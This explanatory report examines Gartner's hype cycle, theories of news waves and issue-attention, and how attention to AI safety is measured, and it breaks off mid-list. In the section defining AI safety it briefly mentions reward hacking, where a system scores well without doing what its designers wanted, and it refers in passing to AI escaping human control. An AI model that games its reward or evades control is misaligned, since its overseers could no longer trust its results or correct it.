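# Hype cycles in technology journalism and attention to AI safety

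## What is a hype cycle, and how is attention to AI safety measured?

A hype cycle is a rise and fall in excitement about a new technology. Inventors and companies make large promises, journalists report them, and investors put in money. Later, when the technology turns out to be harder or less exciting than promised, much of the attention goes elsewhere. In business, the phrase usually refers to a curve of this pattern from the American research and advisory firm Gartner. Artificial intelligence has had several such rises and falls, which people in the field call summers and winters.

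AI also frightens people, and their fear shows up in newspaper articles, opinion polls and parliamentary bills. Whether these coincide with excitement about AI depends a good deal on what one means by "hype", "AI safety" and "attention", since researchers use each term in more than one sense.

### What counts as hype

In everyday speech, hype means exaggeration. Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about the future steer money and effort in the present, use the word for a rise in attention to a technology combined with language that promises more than anyone has shown. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives both criteria: coverage must have increased, and its language must be inflated, with superlatives or talk of revolutions and breakthroughs.

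The rise in coverage is relative to earlier years, so fifty articles a year can be enough if earlier years had far fewer. Communication scholars look at absolute volume instead, because they care about effects on the public. Most readers will never have come across a subject that grew tenfold from five articles to fifty, whereas one that fills a large part of the news for weeks (a "media storm") can change what voters and ministers talk about. Vicsek and colleagues combine the two approaches in the term "massive-scale hype", which covers cases with inflated language, rising coverage and a large total number of articles.

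Their own data show how much the result depends on the baseline. They counted articles with AI as a main subject in the online editions of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number then climbed to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023 after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the year they studied closely, July 2021 to June 2022, coverage was lower than in 2019 but far higher than in the early 2010s. Coders read 208 articles from that year and found that most used neither inflated nor disappointed language, and that disappointed language was more common than inflated language. By the two-part test there was no hype that year, though other scholars were still describing talk about AI as mostly hype.

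For this report, it is better to count capability hype, meaning hype about what AI systems can do or soon will do, separately from alarm, even when one article contains both. Some writers use "hype" to include dystopian fear as well as utopian promise. But if every frightening article about AI counts as hype, fear of AI rises with hype by definition, and we can't test whether the two are related.

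### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner. She had noticed that new technologies tended to get a burst of interest and press coverage, drop out of sight, and turn up again a year or two later. Her drawing rises steeply, falls steeply, then climbs gently and levels off. Gartner divides it into five stages:

1. Innovation Trigger. A breakthrough, demonstration or product launch gets people talking, often before any usable product exists.
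2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Publicity produces some success stories and many failures. A few companies act and most watch.
3. Trough of Disillusionment. Trials fail to deliver, interest wanes, and suppliers merge or go under.
4. Slope of Enlightenment. Companies work out what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream buyers adopt it.

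In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) gave rough adoption figures for the later stages, often well under 5 percent of the potential market at the start of the Slope and about 30 percent when the Plateau begins. They attributed the curve's first rise to "vacuous hype", mainly speculation by journalists when almost nobody has bought anything, and the second to better products and growing adoption. In effect, the hype cycle combines a bell curve for excitement with an S-curve for the technology's actual progress, which is slow at first, then quick, then slow again.

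Gartner has changed how it describes both axes of the curve. On the 2003 chart, the vertical axis was labelled "visibility" and the horizontal axis "maturity". Mark Raskino, who wrote a book about the curve with Fenn, explained in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that Gartner later decided visibility was only a symptom and renamed the vertical axis "expectations", meaning people's belief in an innovation's future value. The page for Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) describes the horizontal axis as relating those expectations to the innovation's proven value over time.

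Visibility is easy to count in a newspaper archive, but expectations are not. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus judgment, guided by stock prices, press mentions and clients' enquiries. The time scale is also loose. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology and up to two decades for a slow one, Raskino spoke of ten to thirty years, and Gartner's 2025 page has three to five. These two problems make the curve hard to refute, though researchers have tried.

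Gartner sells the chart as an aid to timing, mostly to organisations deciding whether to adopt a new technology. The advice printed on the 2003 version was not to join in just because a technology is "in", nor to miss out just because it is "out". Only paying clients get the full research.

The hype cycle is a buyer's guide, which limits its use for understanding fear. In the Trough of Disillusionment, a product disappoints its buyers by doing too little. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that the systems will do too much, or do it for the wrong people, and none of the five stages covers that. Such fear might fade in the Trough, since a machine that can't do its job doesn't look like a threat, but this is a guess because the chart doesn't track fear.

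Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn listed AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly cycle through enthusiasm and disillusionment. They added that an outside event, or even a few prominent articles, can start another cycle.

### What AI safety covers

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them and catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. The most extreme harms it covers are existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical programme to a list of five engineering problems. One of these is "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers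 wanted. People who worry about biased algorithms, unfair decisions or working conditions mostly publish under the name AI ethics instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two fields' papers and finds those subjects, along with the environment, much more prominent in AI ethics.

The boundary between the two is not fixed, however. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports no consensus on what counts as AI safety and argues that the field should cover every kind of harm from AI, including bias and privacy. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped all four but kept effects on jobs,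 a choice of scope that not everyone would agree with.

British ministers narrowed their own institute's focus in much the same way. When Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's coverage of its later name change. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

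Measures of attention to AI safety depend on how safety is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, defining safety around highly capable systems, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Including discrimination would have produced different figures. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their main design decision, and they object that the customary one excludes harm to Black people altogether. Anyone who counts newspaper articles about AI safety also has to choose a definition, and counts based on different definitions are not comparable.

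### Four layers of attention

A society can show attention to AI safety through newspaper coverage, the fears people report, the issues they rank as important, and government action. Researchers have usual ways of measuring each of these.

| Layer | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| News | Number of articles about AI's dangers; safety share (the percentage of all AI articles that deal with those dangers) |
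| Public concern | Percentage of people who tell a pollster that they are worried about AI |
| Salience | How high people rank AI against all other issues, for example whether it makes their top two |
| Policy activity | Hearings, bills, laws and budgets |

The two news measures, the number of articles about AI's dangers and their share of all AI coverage, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 articles about AI one year, 200 of them about its dangers, and 3,000 the next year, 300 of them about its dangers. The number of articles about dangers has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 20 percent to 10 percent. A campaigner could truthfully say that coverage of the dangers is growing, and a critic that excited coverage of AI is growing faster. Much of the disagreement about whether hype helps or hurts AI safety comes from people using different measures.

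Concern and salience are just as easy to confuse. Polls measure concern by asking people whether AI worries them, and salience by asking them to rank it against other issues. Someone who is sincerely worried about AI may still rank rent and hospitals higher. Politicians have reason to care more about the ranking, because people are more likely to vote on the issues they rank highly. Counts of policy activity can also mislead, because they combine very different items. A hearing takes an afternoon while a law can take years, so the laws passed in a given year may reflect the worries of an earlier one.

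Scholars suspect news, more often than any other layer, of influencing the rest. Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think about. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. This is a good model of a salience question. They also coded the campaign news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political information. The correlation between the emphasis in major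 news items and the voters' emphasis was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The figure is startling but fragile, because it rests on a handful of issues in one town over a few weeks. It also compares voters as a group with the press as a group, so it can't show that any particular reader changed priorities after reading the paper, and it can't rule out that editors were following their readers. McCombs and Shaw said that the correlations did not prove the effect. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) recounts how later research moved from the prominence of issues to the attributes that news attaches to them. A surge of articles about AI may make it more prominent among the issues people think about, and the mixture of wonder and danger in those articles may determine which side of AI comes to mind.

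Still, the layers can move separately. In the year from July 2021, when AI coverage in the three American papers had dipped, only a few of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues examined mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, was writing a framework for managing the risks of AI, on orders from Congress, and it published a first draft in March 2022. Someone watching only the newspapers would have concluded that interest had slackened, even though this federal work was going forward.

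Attention to AI safety may follow capability hype. In that case, warnings increase with each impressive new system and decline when people get bored, so the number of safety articles rises and falls with the number of AI articles while the safety share stays roughly flat. Attention may instead follow other events, such as accidents, scandals, elections or public statements by well-known scientists, and then its peaks should fall on dates that have little to do with product launches. Or concern may rise slowly every year, through both booms and disappointments. All three could be true at once: newspaper coverage could follow the hype while underlying worry builds slowly and legislatures act on their own schedules.

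## Do technologies follow the Gartner curve?

Most technologies don't seem to follow the Gartner curve, though the evidence is thin. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically checked the curve against data gathered as events unfolded. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) described the same gap and remarked that the curve's success with corporate clients seemed to be taken as proof that it was valid.

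A fair test would begin with a list of technologies chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. The researcher would count news articles about each one by year and compare the counts with rules set in advance. A peak might be a year with three times the usual coverage, a trough a drop to less than half of the peak, and a recovery the point at which 20 percent of potential buyers own the technology. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but without them, someone who picks out peaks and troughs by eye will find them in almost any data, because any jagged line has a highest point and falls afterwards unless that point comes at the very end.

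A rise and fall in coverage is weak evidence for Gartner's curve, since interest in any news fades as it gets old. The curve also includes a later recovery, which article counts measure poorly. A technology can end up in every home while coverage of it stays low, as with refrigerators. A proper test therefore needs article counts for the rise and fall, and sales or usage figures for the recovery.

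In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on its charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. They then compared three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with outside data, using news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and recommended a mathematical model so that Gartner could put numbers on its analyses.

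Seven years of data on three energy technologies can't show how often technologies follow the curve, especially if a cycle can last thirty years, as Gartner's Mark Raskino acknowledges. The study casts more doubt on where Gartner places technologies along the curve. Without a stated formula, two analysts could put tidal power at different points and nobody could show that either was wrong.

The 2014 paper proposes some of the missing theory. It starts from the logistic curve, a formula for S-shaped growth that scientists first used for populations and contagion, and compares the result with publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which now light many phone screens. The match was good "at least at a qualitative level". But the diodes were one example out of many tests, and because they succeeded, they are little evidence of how often technologies succeed.

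### Alternative fuels, 1980 to 2013

The data on cars are better. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, tracked *New York Times* coverage of seven alternatives to the ordinary gasoline car: methanol, natural gas, hydrogen, biofuels, battery electric cars, hybrids and plug-in hybrids. Their search returned 9,310 articles, and 963 remained after they removed short pieces, passing mentions and irrelevant results. Five coders marked each statement that described a benefit or drawback of the technology.

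Melton and colleagues counted a period as hype if the number of articles and the share of positive evaluations were both rising. This is looser than the two-part test of Vicsek and colleagues because it counts praise whether or not it is inflated.

They found that attention skipped from one fuel to the next. Methanol and natural gas had their turn in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Electric cars followed, after General Motors unveiled a prototype in 1990 and California ordered carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales there zero-emission by 1998. Hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels took over in the early 2000s, and then electric cars came back. The counts for four of these waves show how small some of them were:

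| Wave | Articles a year beforehand | Peak | Result by 2013 or 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, first wave | 1 (1980s) | 25 (1994) | General Motors built barely 1,000 of its EV-1 and scrapped most of them |
| Hydrogen | Fewer than 1 (1990s) | 11 (2003) | Virtually no cars on the market |
| Biofuels | 1 (2003) | 20 (2006 and 2007) | Cars able to use ethanol blends reached 12% of new sales, but most ran on gasoline |
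| Electric cars, second wave | 3 (2000–2005) | 67 (2011) | 0.7% of new sales |

The first three waves followed the left half of Gartner's curve, but mostly not the right half. Melton and colleagues classed methanol, natural gas, hydrogen and the first electric wave as commercial failures, biofuels as mixed, and hybrids as growing.

Coverage of electric cars dropped in the late 1990s and stayed low for about a decade, much as coverage of methanol had dropped a few years before. In 2000, a reader could not have told from the newspaper's archive alone which of the two would return. Carmakers have since sold millions of electric cars, while methanol cars made up 0.0 percent of new American car sales in 2013.

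Whether coverage follows the curve also depends on what is counted. Coverage of individual fuels rose and fell, but the *New York Times*'s total coverage of alternative vehicles grew from an average of two articles a year in the early 1980s to 80 a year between 2008 and 2013, and from 0.02 to 0.4 percent of everything it published. Someone who searched the archive only for "methanol" would see a boom and a bust but miss the sustained, if uneven, growth in coverage of all the fuels together.

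Government funding often rose and fell with press attention. The US Department of Energy raised its annual funding for hydrogen and fuel cells from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then cut it to less than a third of that by 2013. Press attention to biofuels fell sharply after 2008, but the department's funding for biofuel refining stayed at around $200 million a year. Melton and colleagues think politicians also helped create the hype by announcing targets they then missed, such as George H. W. Bush's 500,000 methanol vehicles by 1996 and Barack Obama's million electric cars by 2015.

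The study covers only one newspaper, although Melton and colleagues found similar trends in the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. Its article counts are small, with hydrogen peaking at 11 in a year, less than one a month. The coders agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time, but after correction for chance their agreement was only fair to moderate. All seven technologies had already attracted interest from governments or carmakers, so the study can't show how many inventions never get hyped at all.

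### The ones that nobody remembers

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that the full cycle is rare. Perhaps a fifth of them went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Many others became widely used without the swings in enthusiasm, and some boomed, went bust and did not recover. The Economist estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

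These figures are rough and depend on which inventions count as breakthroughs. People tend to call an invention a breakthrough after it has succeeded. If the selection favored successes, the real rate of recovery is even lower.

The curve may feel familiar because the technologies that complete it end up in every office. Suppose ten technologies follow roughly The Economist's proportions. Two go through the whole cycle. Three boom, crash and never recover. Three spread quietly with no crash, and two never catch on. Of the five that fall into a trough, two come out.

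Suppose five technologies go through a slump and two recover. Twenty years later, an office worker asked to name technologies that slumped will probably name the two that recovered, because they are still in use, and forget the three that died. The recovery rate will then look like two out of two when it was really two out of five. This error is survivorship bias, which means judging from the cases that lasted because the failures are no longer visible.

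The venture capitalist Michael Mullany blamed the same bias after reviewing Gartner's old charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times reprinted. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, and "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view. It also showed speech recognition as nearly ready, decades too early. In the charts since 2000, Mullany found few technologies that had gone through an identifiable cycle, and most of the important ones had not appeared on the charts early in their adoption. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage that the technology writer David Gerard quotes.

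Mullany used Gartner's own charts, which are an imperfect record of what happened to each technology. When a technology disappears between one year's chart and the next, it may have died, or Gartner's analysts may have renamed it, merged it with another or lost interest. The charts also contain only what those analysts thought worth including. They are still a useful test, because one would expect the curve to fit placements made by people who believe in it. Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the Peak.

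Gerard traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who made a more modest claim that holds up better. Fosdick's graph showed publicity for a technology peaking well before the technology was useful to a company's IT department. He wanted to help readers tell technologies with a future from those without one, and did not assume that any given technology would recover. The alternative fuels fit that description well enough, since they got publicity early and became useful late or not at all.

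### A rule of thumb that people believe

Gartner's accounts differ on whether every technology completes the curve. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker concedes that a technology sometimes goes over the Peak, hits the Trough and never comes out. But Gartner's page for its 2025 emerging-technologies chart describes a technology that "inevitably fails to meet" unrealistic expectations and then moves on to gradual innovation and, eventually, true understanding. This second version, which has become the popular one, leaves out technologies that never recover.

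*The AI hype is ending* (Kovanovic, 2024) suggests in its full headline that AI "might actually become useful" now. Promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain have used the Gartner curve with similar optimism, and Gerard objects that they treat it as an excuse for failure. Gerard argues that the Trough is a particularly bad time to invoke the curve, because nobody then has evidence that the product will recover.

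The chart is most defensible as a rule of thumb for buyers. Gartner promises that it will help clients avoid four mistakes: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. This advice would be sensible even if only one technology in five completed the cycle. But no outcome could contradict it, because a company that bought a technology that failed can be said to have adopted too early, and one that missed a success to have given up too soon.

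Some scholars are more interested in how the curve affects people who believe in it. The hype cycle looks like a folk theory, an explanation that practitioners share and act on without having tested it. Steinert and Leifer wrote that it strongly influenced the technology strategies and investments of large companies. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, observes that decision makers often act as if hype cycles were real, although the evidence is mixed. This belief could be partly self-fulfilling. Executives who expect a trough next year might put off buying, and editors who expect one might commission articles on whether the bubble is bursting. Sales and enthusiasm could then fall as expected.

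In the simulation, expectations respond to how well a technology performs, but media coverage amplifies them, and adoption funds further improvement. Those feedbacks are enough to make expectations overshoot, as they do on Gartner's chart. *Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) goes further, arguing that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery, whether or not the technology has matured. A simulation can show that a mechanism could produce the curve, but not how often it does. Still, if the paper is right, even a second wave of enthusiasm is weak evidence that a product has improved.

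### AI on Gartner's charts

Gartner's recent placements of AI have the same naming problem as the fuels. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) declared generative AI, which produces text and images, "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". A year later it was in the Trough of Disillusionment, according to the trade publication BigDATAwire (2025). The reasons the publication gave mostly concerned the buyers. Only 43 percent of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, many teams lacked the skills to manage it, and fewer than half had formal policies on its use.

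That same August, Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the Peak. Agents are programs that make decisions and take actions towards a goal with some independence. They had not been on the emerging-technologies chart the year before (BigDATAwire, *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech*, 2025). Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put them at the Peak again. Only 17 percent of organisations in Gartner's survey had deployed agents, but more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years, the most aggressive plans for any emerging technology in the survey.

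In August 2025, Gartner placed generative AI in the Trough of Disillusionment and AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Many agents run on large language models, which are a form of generative AI, so Gartner had largely the same technology at both stages. An editor could have cited Gartner in a story about AI disappointing its customers or in one about AI taking off.

The charts now also include products for keeping AI under control. In 2025 Gartner placed "AI trust, risk and security management", a set of tools for enforcing a company's policies on its AI systems, at the Peak alongside agents. The 2026 chart for agents has separate entries for governance and security. Gartner (2026) wrote in October that the defining question for companies had shifted from whether they could build with AI to whether they could account for what it was doing and what it cost. By Gartner's account,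 at least, business interest in control grew while excitement about agents was at its height, rather than after disappointment set in. But a company's interest in monitoring its own software is quite different from concern about human extinction.

If newspapers halved their coverage of AI next year, the drop would support neither a believer in the curve who concluded that the useful phase was about to begin nor a sceptic who concluded that the bubble had burst. The Economist's estimate would give a technology in the trough a four in ten chance of coming out, but that is an average over very different inventions, and a fall in coverage doesn't by itself show that AI is in a trough. Reporters may have started using a different word for it, as they moved from hydrogen to electric cars. It would be better to check first whether the articles had moved to a new name, and then to look at what the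 systems can do and how many people use them.

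## Why does news coverage of a technology surge and then fall?

Gartner's curve shows excitement about a technology rising and falling, but it doesn't establish why. Scholars of news and politics have offered several explanations, mostly from studying subjects such as pollution, crime and poverty rather than technologies. They disagree about what ends a surge in coverage. Whether stories about AI's dangers would fade along with stories about its products depends on which explanation is right.

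### Boredom and the bill

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. His essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which the blog post Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Something bad exists, and some experts may already be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
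2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, frighten people, who also assume that someone can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, often from those who benefit from things as they are.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and some get bored. Meanwhile another problem reaches stage two.
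5. Post-problem. The issue gets less attention, with occasional bursts of renewed interest.

In Gartner's cycle, excitement about a product ends when the product disappoints, whereas Downs describes how interest in a problem fades while the problem is "still largely unresolved". If his account applies to AI, alarm will fade once people see that controlling AI would require sacrifices, such as delayed products or lost profits. This could happen while AI systems are improving quickly.

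Downs thought that the problems most likely to go through the cycle had three traits. Only a minority of people suffer from them, usually under 15 percent of the population. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problems aren't, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. According to Simonpoli (2023), a study guide for politics students, Downs included the last trait because much of the public consumes news as entertainment.

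AI's dangers fit the first two traits well. Few people have suffered directly from an AI system escaping human control, and companies, investors and users all gain from rapid development. The third trait is harder to judge, because a machine escaping control would be extremely exciting news, but repeated warnings about one may not be if nothing happened after the earlier warnings. Downs observed that public interest in the problems behind the riots declined sharply once television stopped showing the riots.

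He also claimed that attention settles above its starting level. Problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention, effort and concern than problems the public has yet to discover, partly because governments set up new bodies during stage two and these tend to persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlasted the public's interest in the War on Poverty. (The office itself closed a few years after the essay, although its Head Start preschool programme outlived it by decades.)

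Newspaper counts don't always support Downs's account. The *New York Times* averaged just over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before 2014. It published 705 in 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Within a few years coverage had returned to its old level, and it stayed there until the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when the paper published 1,525. This pattern fits the occasional bursts of interest Downs described, but not the higher level of attention he expected between them, at least in the news.

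### Limited room

Coverage can also fall even if nobody has lost interest. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. The news media and other arenas where people debate public problems each have a finite "carrying capacity", so problems compete for places and need sustained drama to keep them. Attention to a problem in one arena can also increase attention to it in another.

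The blog post *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of the resulting hierarchy of problems. A few have celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep raising them, and most get little.

Competition for news space explains falls in coverage better than rises. A war or an election can push AI off the front page even if neither the technology nor people's opinion of it has changed. Hardy (2016), in *Media Storms*, describes media attention as a zero-sum game and gives the example of a royal wedding that leaves less room for policy news. But we can't predict from scarcity alone which subject will get the space, only that it will probably be a dramatic one.

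Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argue in *AIDS in the 1980s* that Downs's stages and this competition are each a partial explanation. In their account, issues move through stages, or stall at one, because of how they compete for attention.

AI stories compete with other news for coverage, and warnings about AI also compete with other AI stories for technology reporters' time. During a boom, this second kind of competition could raise or lower the share of AI coverage devoted to safety. Product launches could crowd out warnings, but Hardy points out that news outlets can't run an identical item twice, so they look for new angles and sources when a subject dominates the news. A reporter who has already described what a chatbot can do may well turn next to whether it is dangerous. When a war displaces AI from the news, warnings and other AI stories both get less coverage.

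### News that breeds more news

Journalists can amplify a surge in coverage. *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (Vasterman, 2018) defines a "media hype" as a news wave that one event triggers and newsrooms then enlarge through their own routines. A media hype doesn't require inflated promises, so "news wave" is the clearer term.

Vasterman took the idea partly from Mark Fishman's 1978 study of crime reporting. Fishman described a television reporter who combined three small stories under one theme, rising crime against the elderly. Once the theme existed, other reporters looked for crimes that fitted it and found them. The number of stories can therefore rise sharply while the number of crimes stays the same or falls.

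Kepplinger and Habermeier tested the effect in 1995 with events that researchers can count without relying on newspapers, such as earthquakes and serious traffic accidents. According to Vasterman, they found that one highly visible event lowered the threshold for coverage, so the media then reported similar events much more often than before and published more statements and debates on the same theme.

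If AI news works the same way, editors will follow one famous chatbot failure by publishing several lesser ones that they would have ignored a month earlier. Readers may conclude that AI has suddenly become more dangerous, and they could be right, but the articles are poor evidence for it. Vasterman had this difficulty with subjects such as child abuse, for which there is no fixed count independent of the coverage. The wave of coverage can change how people define the problem, and it makes victims and institutions more willing to report incidents.

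News waves are usually short. In *News waves in a changing media landscape 1950-2014*, van Atteveldt, Ruigrok and colleagues (2018) searched almost four million articles from the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*. They used software to group words that often appeared together into topics, then to find bursts, when a topic's six-day average was more than three standard deviations above its mean. A burst counted as a wave if it lasted at least seven days and passed four standard deviations on one of them, or if it reached six on a single day. The typical wave had a small lead-up, a sharp, narrow peak and a slow decline.

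The researchers expected waves to become more common as competition between news outlets increased, because copying a rival's story is cheaper than starting a new one and editors fear missing what everyone else has. Instead they found a U-shape, with more waves in the 1950s than in the 1970s. So news outlets were chasing the same stories before the internet, and commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

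A method for detecting short bursts can't detect a two-year boom. An AI boom would have to consist of many waves, with new events setting off the next before the last has died away.

Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two Faces of Media Attention*, set out to measure the largest surges, which they call media storms. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, give the thresholds:

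- coverage of the subject grows to at least two and a half times the previous week's;
- it takes up at least 20 percent of the front page;
- it lasts at least a week.

Boydstun and her colleagues admit that these numbers are "somewhat arbitrary". Their data contain 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* between 1996 and 2006, or about 54 a week. A storm in the *Times* therefore needs roughly 11 front-page stories in a week, after a week with no more than four. They found 112 storms in those eleven years.

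By this definition, a storm requires a jump in coverage, however heavy the coverage already is. A subject with eight front-page stories every week for a year would never count as a storm, because it would need 20 in one week to make the jump. AI could therefore be one of the most reported subjects of a year without causing a storm, and someone who looked only for storms would miss most of the boom in coverage.

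### Alarm that spreads by example

People also take cues from one another about what to fear. In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Some repeat it because they assume everyone else must know something, and others because disagreeing would make them look bad.

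Walgrave and colleagues describe a related model in which people privately object to something, such as sexual harassment, but speak up only when they think enough others will. This makes the outcome very sensitive to small differences in how many others each person waits for. Suppose ten researchers at an AI company all privately believe that a system is unsafe. One will say so whatever happens, another will speak after one colleague has, another after two, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the researcher who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first researcher speaks, and newspapers have one objector to quote instead of ten.

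The private worry and the system are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic would not change if all ten researchers were wrong. A cascade can spread a false warning just as fast as a true one that people had been too nervous to repeat, so the size of an outcry is a poor guide to the size of the danger. A sudden outcry also does not show that someone has manufactured a panic. Judging whether a warning is right requires looking at the evidence behind it.

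Cascades explain well why alarm can jump within days, but they don't explain why it ends. Enthusiasm for a new product could spread in the same way.

### Companies supply the occasions

If a boom needs a steady supply of new events, technology companies are well placed to provide them. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises a 2018 study of British media led by J. Scott Brennen at the Reuters Institute in Oxford. Nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also provided 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. In Canada, another team found that journalists treated AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices.

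One launch may not be enough to set off a surge in coverage, however. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within days. According to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a review by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, online coverage didn't really pick up until January and February 2023. By then BuzzFeed had announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a rival called Bard. Business channels covered the story more than general cable news did. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, told the Tow Center that smaller newsrooms, shrinking budgets and the need for search traffic help explain the "breathless" tone of the coverage.

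If this account is right, coverage should peak around launches and fall when companies have less to announce, which anyone can check by comparing dates.

Sources may also affect the tone. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people quoted in their sample of 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 had a stake in the AI product discussed, either as sellers or as researchers developing it.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
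|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but they don't prove that the quotations changed the tone. An article about a new product will naturally quote its makers and describe what it does, whereas one about biased software may not quote them. Newspapers also differed in how they handled sources with a stake in the subject. Of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only such sources, 38 percent still emphasised drawbacks, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism. At the *Wall Street Journal* the figure was 7 percent.

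### Does the press hype AI?

Newspapers can evidently rely on companies for sources and subjects, and lean slightly in their favour, without hyping the technology. In the sample as a whole, 46 percent of the articles emphasised benefits and 37 percent emphasised costs, and over half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Grandiose language usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

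The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They too found less hype than critics had supposed. The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome. Magalhães and Smit call this "mediated technological drama". All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

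Magalhães argues that the journalists served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable. But drama probably conveys AI safety concerns better than advertising would, because a drama needs a threat.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, is much harsher about the period after ChatGPT came out. He examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found four elements in the hype:

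- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge although they often made things up. ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything!"
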